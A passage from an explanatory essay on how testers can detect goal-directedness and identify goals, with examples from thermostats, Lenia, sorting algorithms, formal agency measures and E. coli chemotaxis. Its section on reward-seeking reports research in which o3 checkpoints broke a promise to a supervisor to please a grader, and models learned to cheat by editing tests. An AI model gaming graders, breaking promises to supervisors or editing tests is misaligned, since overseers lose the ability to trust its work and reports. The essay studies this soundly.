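Beni and Friston (2024) build on Mayr's ideas and propose measuring goal-directedness by the "temporal thickness" of a system's internal model, which is roughly how far into the future the model reaches. A tester might detect this by checking whether the system acts before a predictable disturbance. A thermostat, though, compensates for disturbances without any model of the future.

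Heylighen requires an attractor far from equilibrium, which excludes the marble because a resting marble needs no energy supply. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object to simply equating goals with attractors. On that view, whatever state an animal ended up in would be its goal, so it could never fail, and its ultimate goal would be to die. Heylighen's energy condition answers the objection about death, since a dead body drifts toward equilibrium. But it doesn't exclude von Bertalanffy's tub, which stays at 200 liters only while the tap is running.

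McShea, who helped devise the persistence score, explains goal-directedness by what lies outside the system. In his field theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it back when it strays, as a chemical gradient directs a bacterium. But a bowl does much the same to a marble, so the marble would count as goal-directed too. Some philosophers accept this consequence. According to Tugby, Babcock follows McShea in describing goals in terms of forces and argues that goal-directedness occurs throughout nonliving nature. A tester who agrees still needs to describe what the thermostat does that the marble doesn't.

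Tugby draws on the debate about dispositions, such as fragility. Philosophers tried to define a disposition by what would happen under certain conditions, but those conditions can remove the disposition. In Tugby's example, a cat waits at a mousehole to catch a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as one appeared, so the cat would never chase the mouse. Similarly, a trading program that shuts down when prices jump would seem to have no goal if someone tested it with a price jump.

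Something outside the system can also produce the expected result. A foam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if the noise annoyed a bystander enough to tear it apart. Similarly, a company's debt may return to 40% because its lender enforces a limit.

Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of a system, one that explains the system's persistence and equifinality rather than consisting of them. He leaves open how persistent such a power must be. If the threshold is low, the marble's tendency to roll downhill may count as goal-directed.

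Hill and colleagues emphasize the capacity for mistakes. One marker for an injury is a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that the injury exposes. Blood clots when platelets, the cell fragments that help form a clot, meet this sequence. Platelets sometimes meet it on a fatty deposit in an artery, and the resulting clot can block the artery even though there was no wound. Similarly, a stretched stomach helps end a meal hours before the food has nourished the body.

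A marble in a bowl can't mistake another spot for the bottom, because it doesn't respond to a marker for the bottom. A compass needle is harder to exclude. It swings back to north after a push, and a nearby magnet can make it point the wrong way. This is a mistake only if north was its goal, and the needle may simply have lined up with the strongest magnetic field. Hill and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting from survival goals, such as finding food, but a pricing program has no survival goals.

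Barandiaran and Rama consider the whole course of an action. A goal-directed agent starts the action in relation to the goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and ends it appropriately. The agent moves on after succeeding, but after failing it may improve its method, try another or turn to a different goal. Repeating the same act can be sensible, as when someone knocks on a door several times, but a faulty washing machine that runs the same cycle forever is not pursuing a goal.

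This account suits tasks such as fetching a drink but fits maintenance less well. The kidneys never finish controlling the water in the blood, so they never move on. A delivery robot could go through all the stages, but Barandiaran and Rama would still doubt that it had a goal of its own if success and failure made no difference to it. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether success and failure make a difference to the robot.

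### Checks a tester can run

None of these proposals separates all the cases correctly, but several of them suggest practical checks.

One test is whether the system uses more energy when the disturbance is larger. The thermostat's heater uses more fuel on colder nights, while the marble uses no energy of its own. A steady flow of energy isn't enough, since the tub's tap supplies ten liters a minute whatever the water level. Electricity is a poor measure for software, because a computer may use about the same power whether or not the program has anything to correct. The fees a trading program pays to sell unwanted shares are more informative, as is the money a company spends repaying a loan early.

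A lasting push is also a useful test. If someone leaves a hose running into the tub at one liter a minute, the level settles at 11/0.05, or 220 liters. A steady sideways force equal to a tenth of the marble's weight will hold it about 3 centimeters off center in a round bowl with a radius of 30 centimeters. An integrating controller would return all the way despite the push. But an incomplete return doesn't prove that a system is passive, because the thermostat with a loop gain of −30 also leaves the room slightly too cold for as long as the cold snap lasts.

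The psychologist William James described another difference in 1890. Iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they just press against it, but Romeo finds a way around or over a wall, even if he has to walk away from Juliet first. A pendulum also moves away from its resting point when it overshoots, but a marble released from rest never begins by rolling uphill, so the tester should start with the system at rest.

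Suppose a trading program that aims to hold no shares has 700 left, and its broker starts to accept sales only in lots of 1,000. If the program buys 300 more and then sells all 1,000, it has taken a detour. The persistence score would count the purchase as a move in the wrong direction, so the tester has to look for detours separately. Detours are much harder to recognize in slow systems. A company may borrow more to build a factory whose profits will pay off its debts, but for years it will look as if it is losing control of its debt.

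The tester can also block the system's usual method. If the sales platform freezes the shop's price, a program that protects market share might offer free delivery instead. The new method should be one the system wasn't already using. Otherwise the magnetic pendulum would pass, because gravity still returns the weight after someone removes the magnet. The kidneys and muscles might fail this stricter check, so a failure is weak evidence against a goal.

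Blocking the system's sensing, as in Powers's test, is the most informative check because passively stable systems, such as the marble in the bowl and the tub, have no sensor to block. If the system is goal-directed, the correction should stop even though the system can still act, as when a thermostat's sensor is disconnected but its heater still works. The owner of a fast program can block its sensing by giving a test copy old prices. Nobody can do this to a company, but an accounting error can have a similar effect. If an error hides part of the company's debt for a decade, and managers hold the reported figure at 40% while the true one climbs, they were probably steering by the reported figure. The check gives no clear answer when sensing and acting are the same process, as in Daisyworld, a model planet whose flowers steady its temperature as they grow.

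| Check | Very fast systems | Very slow systems |
|---|---|---|
| More spending for larger disturbances | Usable with records of trades and fees | Usable with detailed accounts |
| Full return under a lasting push | Usable, with many repeats | Usable after a permanent change, but takes decades |
| Detour from a standing start | Usable if the time stamps are fine enough | Rarely usable |
| New method when the usual one is blocked | Usable on a test copy | Usable when a new law or similar event blocks a method |
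| No return without sensing | Usable with the owner's help | Usable only when the system's information was wrong |

The marble, the tub and the compass needle fail all five checks. The original thermostat passes three but fails the other two, because it has only one method and takes no detours. Passing those two checks can therefore strengthen the case for a goal, but failing them can't refute it.

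### Patterns that turn away from hidden regions

Lenia is a computer simulation on a grid in which every cell has a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed rule changes each cell's value based on a weighted average of the values of the cells around it. Some starting arrangements produce a blob that keeps its shape while moving across the grid.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Cool, Hartl and colleagues tested four of these patterns by hiding parts of the grid. The rule ignored the hidden cells and gave the visible ones more weight, which could make a pattern fall apart. Cool and colleagues started each pattern in 360 directions in each of ten layouts and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the patterns tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. One began to turn before its body reached the hidden region, because the rule also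 uses cells some distance away. The fourth pattern usually died on contact.

Cool and colleagues then hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each point on each pattern's body. A patch on the right side made the pattern turn left, and vice versa. The spots where a patch caused a sharp turn were next to those where it destroyed the pattern, and sharp turns happened only during long recoveries in which the shape became badly distorted. The patterns turn because they recover their shape but not their heading. Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so a pattern can recover while facing a new way. Cool and colleagues call this *partial equifinality*.

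There is better evidence that the patterns are directed at keeping their shape than at avoiding hidden regions. Their shape returns after many different disturbances, and their turn away from hidden regions seems to be a by-product of that return. Cool and colleagues also suggest that keeping the shape is the more fundamental goal, and note that the patterns could have turned toward the hidden regions instead.

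It is harder to tell whether the return to a shape is more than passive stability. Nothing in Lenia corresponds to energy, and the computer's electricity use doesn't show whether a pattern is recovering. Cool and colleagues think this counts against Heylighen's condition, which would exclude Lenia's patterns however varied their behavior. Blocking the sensing doesn't help either, because a single rule does both the sensing and the acting. One pattern does seem to have two methods. It often skirts a hidden region, but sometimes, when it meets one head-on, it collapses into a different shape and re-emerges in the opposite direction. Which method it uses seems to depend on how it meets the region, not on whether the other method has failed.

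Cool and colleagues suggest putting marbles, Lenia's patterns and living things on a single scale by the complexity of their attractors. They don't yet have a way to measure that complexity, and Bedau's absurd pendulum shows that added complexity may have nothing to do with goals. The scale would at least not depend on speed. Lenia's patterns glide faster on a faster computer, so Cool and colleagues count recovery time in simulation steps.

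### Lists that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2025), Zhang, Goldstein and Levin used standard methods for sorting numbers, in which nothing is hidden, to model how developing animals can put their organs in the right places even from very abnormal starting arrangements. In their version, each number follows its own simple rule instead of being moved by a central program, and some numbers are broken. The sorting process could still work around the broken numbers, sometimes by making the list less orderly for a while.

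This looks like Romeo's detour, but a tester should first check how the measure of order works. Suppose a list starts as 3, 4, 1, 2, and each number swaps with the number on its right whenever that number is smaller. None of the numbers is broken, and the rule involves no planning.

| List | Neighboring pairs in order | Pairs in the wrong order, near or far |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 2 of 3 | 4 |
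| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Counting only neighboring pairs shows the list getting worse before it gets better, even though counting all pairs shows it improving at every step. A detour is more convincing if it appears on both measures, and if it appears only when a number is broken.

The list also passes checks that the marble fails. If the rule can no longer compare neighboring numbers, the sorting stops, even though the numbers can still move. If someone shuffles the list while the rule is running, the list returns to sorted order. A behavioral tester should therefore count sorted order as the list's goal, for the same reason that 20°C is the thermostat's, even though the tester knows every line of the code. A program that sorts the list once and then stops has equifinality but not persistence, because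 a later shuffle leaves the list out of order.

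## Working out which goal the behavior serves

A tester may have good evidence that a system is pursuing a goal and still be wrong about which one. A record of behavior usually fits several goals, and recording more of the same behavior doesn't narrow them down.

### Why one record fits several goals

Behavior that serves a final goal can look the same as behavior that serves a means to another goal. For example, a pricing program may hold its shop's market share at 30% as its final goal, or only because a steady share currently brings the most profit. Either way, the program cuts its price when the share falls.

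Two variables can also move together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have told the two goals apart in the training levels.

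In a short record, a long-term goal can look like a short-term one. Suppose a company cuts its debt from 60% of its assets to 40% over four years, because it needs a good credit rating to take out an enormous loan in the fifth. An analyst who had only those four years of accounts would conclude that the company is aiming for low debt.

Sometimes a system never reaches its goal, so observers can't identify the goal by seeing the system reach it. Israel Scheffler described this as the problem of the missing goal-object. A cat can wait all day at a mousehole where no mouse lives, so its behavior can't be directed toward an actual mouse. The philosopher Douglas Ehring raised the harder case of impossible goals. For example, people spent centuries trying to draw a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge, before mathematicians proved it impossible.

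A test that counts how often a system reaches its goal would give a score of zero to both the cat with no mouse to catch and the people trying to square the circle, though both were clearly after something. For the cat, the tester can release a mouse and see whether the cat pounces. The tester can't supply an impossible goal, but can still look at what makes the system change course. Someone trying to square the circle keeps the constructions that come closer, drops the others, and would probably stop if a friend convinced them that one had worked.

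### Making candidate goals come apart

The practical remedy is to create situations in which the candidate goals call for different actions. For the game-playing program, moving the coin to the left is enough. With more candidates, the tester writes down what each one predicts and chooses disturbances that separate them. Suppose a rival shop cuts its price and the pricing program follows. Before going further, the tester lists four candidate goals:

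| Candidate goal | Rival cuts its price | Rival offers free delivery | Holiday rush doubles everyone's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a 30% share of sales | Cut | Cut | No change |
| Match the rival's price | Cut | No change | No change |
| Sell 1,000 items a day | Cut | Cut | Raise |
| Charge 20% more than the wholesale cost | No change | No change | No change |

The rival's price cut rules out only the last of the four candidate goals. Repeating it, even a thousand times, would not separate the other three, but the free delivery offer and the holiday rush do.

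The table can't rule out a goal that isn't in it. The program could be protecting its share to make a profit. To test that, the tester would have to find a situation in which a smaller share is more profitable.

### Does an AI model serve its developers or its grader?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens the behavior that produced high-scoring ones. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. The two tendencies produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

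The obvious test is to tell the model that the grader wants something different. But the model may not believe it, or may recognize a test and act accordingly. In one transcript, a model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader before the test began:

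1. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of computer code and users prefer another.
2. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, so that the tested model couldn't just copy the behavior.
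3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another on documents in which the two parties' preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The swap matters because a model that serves users might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference, models trained to please a particular party changed their behavior by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Describing two parties with opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

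Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from one training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

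For their main results, Højmark and colleagues compare rates on a scale that doesn't squeeze differences near 0% and 100%:

gap = ln(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) − ln(r₂ / (1 − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates in the two copies. The gap in promise-breaking is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.75 for the early one. The comparison between copies is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much reading about honesty had this effect by itself.

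The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents described conflicts among these other parties, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become better at absorbing documents. However, the evidence that siding with the grader increased was mixed on two of the four main tasks.

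To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tasks. They attribute this to the model's training rather than the method, noting that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that training moved it toward users. This explanation is plausible, but needing it for one of three results makes the check less convincing. A better check used models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After that training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models and from 2 to 15 in another.

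The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents also changed the model being tested, perhaps in unintended ways. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because models often failed to recall the documents while working, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method many times to get reliable results. They also compared only four parties, so the model's behavior may be directed more at something they didn't include.

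Højmark and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether a model seeks the grader's approval as its final goal or as a means of avoiding further training that would change some other goal. They count both as reward-seeking, since the two look the same while a grader is present. The model's behavior in the two cases could differ sharply once the grader can no longer affect anything the model is after.

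### Comparing an agent with a device

Several researchers have turned the search for a goal into a calculation. One approach starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought the stance was worth taking when it helps with prediction. It helps a lot with a network that plays the board game Go, because "it is trying to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's millions of settings. A thermostat is a borderline case, and the stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve.

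Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of model. A *device* follows rules that link what it senses to what it does, while an *agent* chooses the best action for some goal, apart from occasional errors. If the tester considers both equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + B)

where A is the probability that the agent models gave to the recorded behavior, and B is the probability that the device models gave to it.

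Suppose the tester records ten price changes. A model in which the program protects market share gives each change a probability of 0.9. A model in which it copies the rival gives 0.9 to eight of them and 0.1 to the other two. The eight cancel out, so all the evidence comes from the other two. A is therefore 9 × 9, or 81, times as large as B, and the probability that the program is an agent is 81/82, or about 99%.

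Orseau and colleagues average over many agent models and many device models. They used a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, which gave their agents four possible goals. Their devices reacted to the last move and to whatever was directly ahead, which allows more than 100 trillion sets of rules. Some set of rules will fit almost any path, but the average also includes all the sets that don't fit, so this flexibility lowers the device models' average fit.

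A path that went straight to a balloon favored the agent models by about 940 to 1. A much clumsier path, which took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, favored them by nearly 100,000 to 1, partly because it was longer and that balloon was hard to reach. Running in circles for 25 steps favored the device models by more than 200 million to 1. Following the walls also favored the device models. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the method could not have identified an agent with that goal.

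An explanation can also get a high probability even if it fits the behavior badly. Orseau and colleagues tested 100 moves chosen at random from the four directions and got a 92% probability that they came from a device. But a model that picks directions at random would have given those moves about 20 times the probability that the device models did. The tester should therefore include a null model like this one in the comparison.

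The method assumes that the system makes one choice per time step, so the tester has to match the time steps to the speed of the system's decisions. If the steps are too short, a system that keeps moving in the same direction is easy to predict from its last move, which can make it look more like a device. The basic version also assumes that the goal stays the same throughout the record. When one path headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the device models explained it better than an agent model with a fixed goal. Once Orseau and colleagues let the modeled agent switch goals, the agent model explained the path clearly better.

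### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions affected the world differently, provided it has a chance to learn about the change. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

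In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The squares are icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
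|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Ice sends it the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that is after cheese should learn to go left in both new situations. A mouse that always goes right would do just as well in the original situation, so an observer can tell the two apart only by changing the situation.

The test can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose the experimenter now delivers the cheese at random, wherever the mouse is standing, and then reverses the ice again. If the mouse still adjusts its choice to end up on the right, that position was its goal. If it stops adjusting, the position was only a means to the cheese. For the pricing program, the tester would fix the shop's profit in advance and check whether the program still defends its market share.

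An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. It compensates for cold weather but not for a change in what its switch does. Ashby's homeostat, which tries new connections until something works, could pass. Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent. They say the same about most AI programs trained by reinforcement learning. The trained program usually can't adapt once its developers freeze it, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different environment. Højmark and colleagues addressed this by training their copies further before testing them.

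The test therefore depends heavily on the system's timescale. As with the homeostat, the tester has to leave the change in place until the system has finished adapting. This might take a few weeks for a pricing program that retrains every night and many years for a company.

The list of variables matters just as much, because if the tester leaves out the real goal, the method will label something that leads to it as the goal instead. A tester who recorded the mouse's position but not the cheese would conclude that the mouse's goal was a position. Kenton and colleagues' proof that the method finds the right answer also assumes that agents always choose the best available action, which few real systems do.

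### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues combine parts of both approaches in a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better a tester can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

The tester first assigns a number, the utility, to each outcome. In another example with a mouse, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The tester then works out how a system with this goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level, the model is as random as it can be while still achieving that much utility on average, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single choice, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is the level of competence. The score is

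MEG = the maximum, over all values of β, of the sum over all choices of the average of [ln q − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and q is the probability that the model gave to the action the system took.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β is 0.69, because e^0.69 is 2 and e^−0.69 is 0.5, which gives a probability of 2/2.5, or 80%. The average of ln q is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Choosing between the two directions at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

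A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. MEG can therefore handle avoidance, unlike the chance-corrected persistence score, but the tester has to check the sign of β to know whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding the cheese.

The score adds up over choices, which favors fast systems. A company that makes one yes-or-no decision a year can score at most 6.9 in ten years, while a trading program that makes a thousand a second can score up to 693 in one second. Dividing each score by its maximum makes the comparison fairer.

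MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through some earlier one, the system must score at least as high for the earlier outcome, provided the tester allows every possible way of valuing it. As they put it, a system that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow. This helps testers find out whether a system has any long-term goal, since the evidence will appear early, but it makes identifying the goal harder, because the highest-scoring outcome may only be a means to it.

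One of their experiments shows a similar problem with broad and narrow goals. They calculated the best route to a goal area on a grid, then enlarged the area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they let a neural network search for the utility that best predicted the same behavior, the score for the four-square case was 35.4. The best route always led to the nearest squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted it better. Someone who trusted the highest score would have named too narrow a goal. A better test would be to block the nearest squares and see whether the system takes a new route to the others.

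The score is also meaningless if the list of variables includes the system's own actions as possible goals. Every system that acts predictably then gets the maximum score, because it can be "aiming" to do exactly what it does. To calculate the score, the tester must also know how the environment would respond to other choices. This is easy for a grid or a simulated market, but nobody can rerun a company's last ten years with different decisions.

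### The argument that nobody can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness has no objective measure. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To measure whether a system pursues a goal, someone has to specify the goal and choose a model of the system and its environment.
2. Anyone can specify a goal more or less finely, and the behavior doesn't settle how finely.
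3. The model rests on further assumptions, such as where one agent ends and its environment begins.
4. So the measurement shows how well a model fits the system, not a property that the system has by itself.

A mouse that eats a piece of cheese illustrates the second step. Did it want that particular piece, any cheese, or only the protein? Would it still have gone for the cheese if it had to wait to eat it? An experimenter can test each of these possibilities, but can always ask a more specific question about the goal.

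In a maze with no cheese, walking about at random is as good a strategy as any, so MEG gives every behavior a score of zero. They also object that the measure breaks down in this case and is too permissive, because every behavior is then equally directed toward cheese. But a score of zero wouldn't lead an experimenter to credit the mouse with a goal it doesn't have. The possible error is overlooking a mouse that is in fact searching for cheese, which the experimenter can fix by adding some.

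Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) raised a harder problem by proving that behavior alone can't show what people want if they don't always act rationally. Behavior depends on both a person's preferences and how they act on them, and many combinations produce the same behavior. Suppose someone always takes the shortest road home. They may want to get home and be good at it. They may want to stay away from home but be so bad at it that they always do the opposite of what they should. Or they may have no preferences and follow a rule that happens to lead home. All three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, including untested ones, so no experiment can separate them. Only an added assumption about how rational the person is can do that, which is why researchers call this a no-free-lunch result.

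Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't determine which goal a behavior serves. Reversing both the preferences and the way of acting on them leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the explanation hardly any longer, like adding two minus signs to a computer program. An explanation without preferences may even be the shortest.

### What prediction can settle

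Dennett accepted that attributing a goal is an interpretation, but he didn't think this made goals imaginary. In "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. He also imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker ordered shares. The Martians would still miss something if they didn't see that many other movements, or even another broker, could have placed the same order. This pattern is much like equifinality, and it exists whether or not the Martians notice it.

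On this view, a candidate goal is justified by how well it predicts what the system will do under new disturbances. The tester has to write down the predictions before seeing the results, as in the table for the pricing program, because almost any goal can be made to fit a record afterward. If several goals have fit equally well so far, the simplest is the better guess. For example, "keep a 30% share" is a better guess than "keep a 30% share except in leap years", and the tester can drop the simpler goal if a leap year proves it wrong.

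This also makes Armstrong and Mindermann's result much less of a problem for a behavioral test. If several explanations predict the same behavior in every possible situation, a shop that wants to know what its pricing program will do can use any of them. The result matters more for helping people get what they want, since helping someone get home would be a mistake if they were really trying to stay away.

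A tester should worry about goals that produce the same behavior in every situation tested so far but different behavior in others. A model that serves its developers and a model that seeks reward behave most differently when no grader is present, which is also when nobody is checking. No number of successful predictions about supervised behavior can rule out such a difference.

Predicting a system's behavior still requires choosing what to measure. Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a system's agency has to be measured relative to a frame of reference, which includes the boundary around the system and the standard for what counts as its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard would agree, and they suggest studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents instead. But whoever builds the simulation also has to choose its boundaries and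 variables.

Testers can still measure which goal a behavior serves even though the answer depends on the frame. A train's speed also depends on whether the observer is on the platform or in another train, but once the frame is stated, a measurement of that speed can be right or wrong. Testers can likewise report the boundary, the variables, the time window and the candidate goals along with the result.

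Some frames also lead to wrong predictions. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common training method in which one part of an AI system, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The system can be accurately described as one agent that aims for reward, or as two agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims for whatever the critic rates highly. But someone who treats the critic as the only agent, and the actor as part of its environment, will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, and will be wrong about what it does next.

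## Trying the tests on microbes, whose mechanisms are known

Biologists know almost molecule by molecule how some single cells steer. A tester can therefore judge from behavior alone whether such a cell is goal-directed, then check that judgment against the mechanism.

### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims in a straight line (a run) for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at two places at once, so it compares the concentration now with that of a moment ago. When the concentration of an attractive chemical (an attractant) is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs toward higher concentrations last longer and it climbs the gradient, although it never chooses a direction.

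The bacterium senses attractant with receptors that switch between an active and an inactive state. Active receptors trigger a chain of reactions that makes the bacterium tumble, and attractant makes the receptors less likely to be active. In a uniformly rich area, the bacterium tumbles rarely at first, but its tumbling rate returns to the old level within minutes, although the attractant is still present. Biologists call this return *perfect adaptation*. It requires a further mechanism, because the one described so far would keep the tumbling rate low for as long as the attractant remained. According to *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a textbook chapter, perfect adaptation works over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

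Older models could reproduce the return only if the cell's reaction rates had exactly the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that doesn't need such luck. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. In the simplest version, CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors, so

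rate of change of tags = R − B × A / (K + A)

where A is the receptors' activity, R is the rate at which CheR adds tags, B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. The number of tags stops changing when

A = K × R / (B − R)

Suppose R is 1, B is 3 and K is 1, so the activity settles at 0.5. Added attractant cuts it to 0.25. CheB now removes only 0.6 tags per unit of time while CheR still adds 1, so the tags build up until the activity returns to 0.5.

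The formula for A does not include the concentration of attractant, so attractant left in the water does not change the receptors' final activity. The bacterium therefore passes the check for a full return under a lasting push, which von Bertalanffy's tub fails.

When Barkai and Leibler randomly changed all the rates in their model by a factor of two, more than 80% of the altered versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied much more.

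Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this in living cells. They engineered bacteria so that they could set the amount of CheR, then added a large dose of attractant and filmed the tumbling. These are some of their results, as the textbook chapter reads them off their graphs:

| CheR, relative to normal | Usual tumbles per second | Time to adapt | Precision (1 = full return) |
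|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 minutes | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 13 minutes | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 minutes | 0.82 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1 minute | 0.98 |

The usual tumbling rate more than tripled and the adaptation time fell by a factor of 22, but the precision showed no clear trend. A tester who watched the bacteria in the first row for only five minutes would have missed most of their return to the usual tumbling rate.

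Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognized the mechanism as the integrating controller from the section on disturbances, which engineers already used. The tags keep a running total of how far the activity has been from its usual level, and the total keeps changing until the deviation is gone. Yi and colleagues also argue that some form of integral feedback is necessary for the activity to return completely to its usual level without fine-tuned rates.

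If they are right, a tester could have inferred the general form of the mechanism from behavior. Seeing one cell return completely to its usual tumbling rate would not have been enough, because a finely tuned cell could do that too. Comparing many bacteria would help, because even genetically identical ones differ widely in their usual tumbling rate and adaptation time, yet they all adapt precisely.

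### Is the bacterium after food?

Powers's test identifies the receptors' activity as the controlled variable, because attractant disturbs it and a change in the number of tags cancels the disturbance. But a steady level of activity is an odd goal for a bacterium. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats perfect adaptation as a consequence of sensing change over time. The cell resets its receptors' activity much as a cook resets a kitchen scale to zero before adding the next ingredient. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* argues more generally that adaptations are indispensable to a cell but not its objective, which is to keep its biological functions going.

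If the bacterium controlled this variable perfectly, it could not climb, because the tags would cancel every change immediately and it would tumble equally often whichever way it swam. But an integrating controller always lags behind a disturbance that keeps growing, leaving a deviation equal to the disturbance's growth rate multiplied by the time constant. While the bacterium swims toward more attractant, its receptors stay less active than usual, so it tumbles less and keeps going. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that a swimming cell's own movements change what it senses next, which can keep the system away from its resting state. A tester who took the deviation in receptor activity only as a sign of poor control would miss that the bacterium needs it to climb.

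The mechanism also makes the bacterium's tiny persistence score more believable, because a bacterium that steers only by lengthening some of its runs should have a small bias.

A tester can use two chemicals to check whether the bacterium is climbing toward food or toward whatever its receptors detect. Barkai and Leibler note that the network responds to any change in the environment that affects receptor activity, so a worthless chemical that acts on the receptors as food does should attract the bacteria, while a nutritious one that no receptor detects should not. The tester would then conclude that the bacterium's goal is a high concentration of attractant. Getting food is the behavior's function, which Okasha distinguishes from a goal. Hill and colleagues, who start from survival goals, would instead say that the bacterium is pursuing food and approaches the worthless chemical by mistake.

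Blocking only the sensing is hard in this case, because removing the enzyme CheR stops the action as well as the correction. Bacteria without CheR did not tumble in Alon and colleagues' experiment.

### A slime mold in a maze

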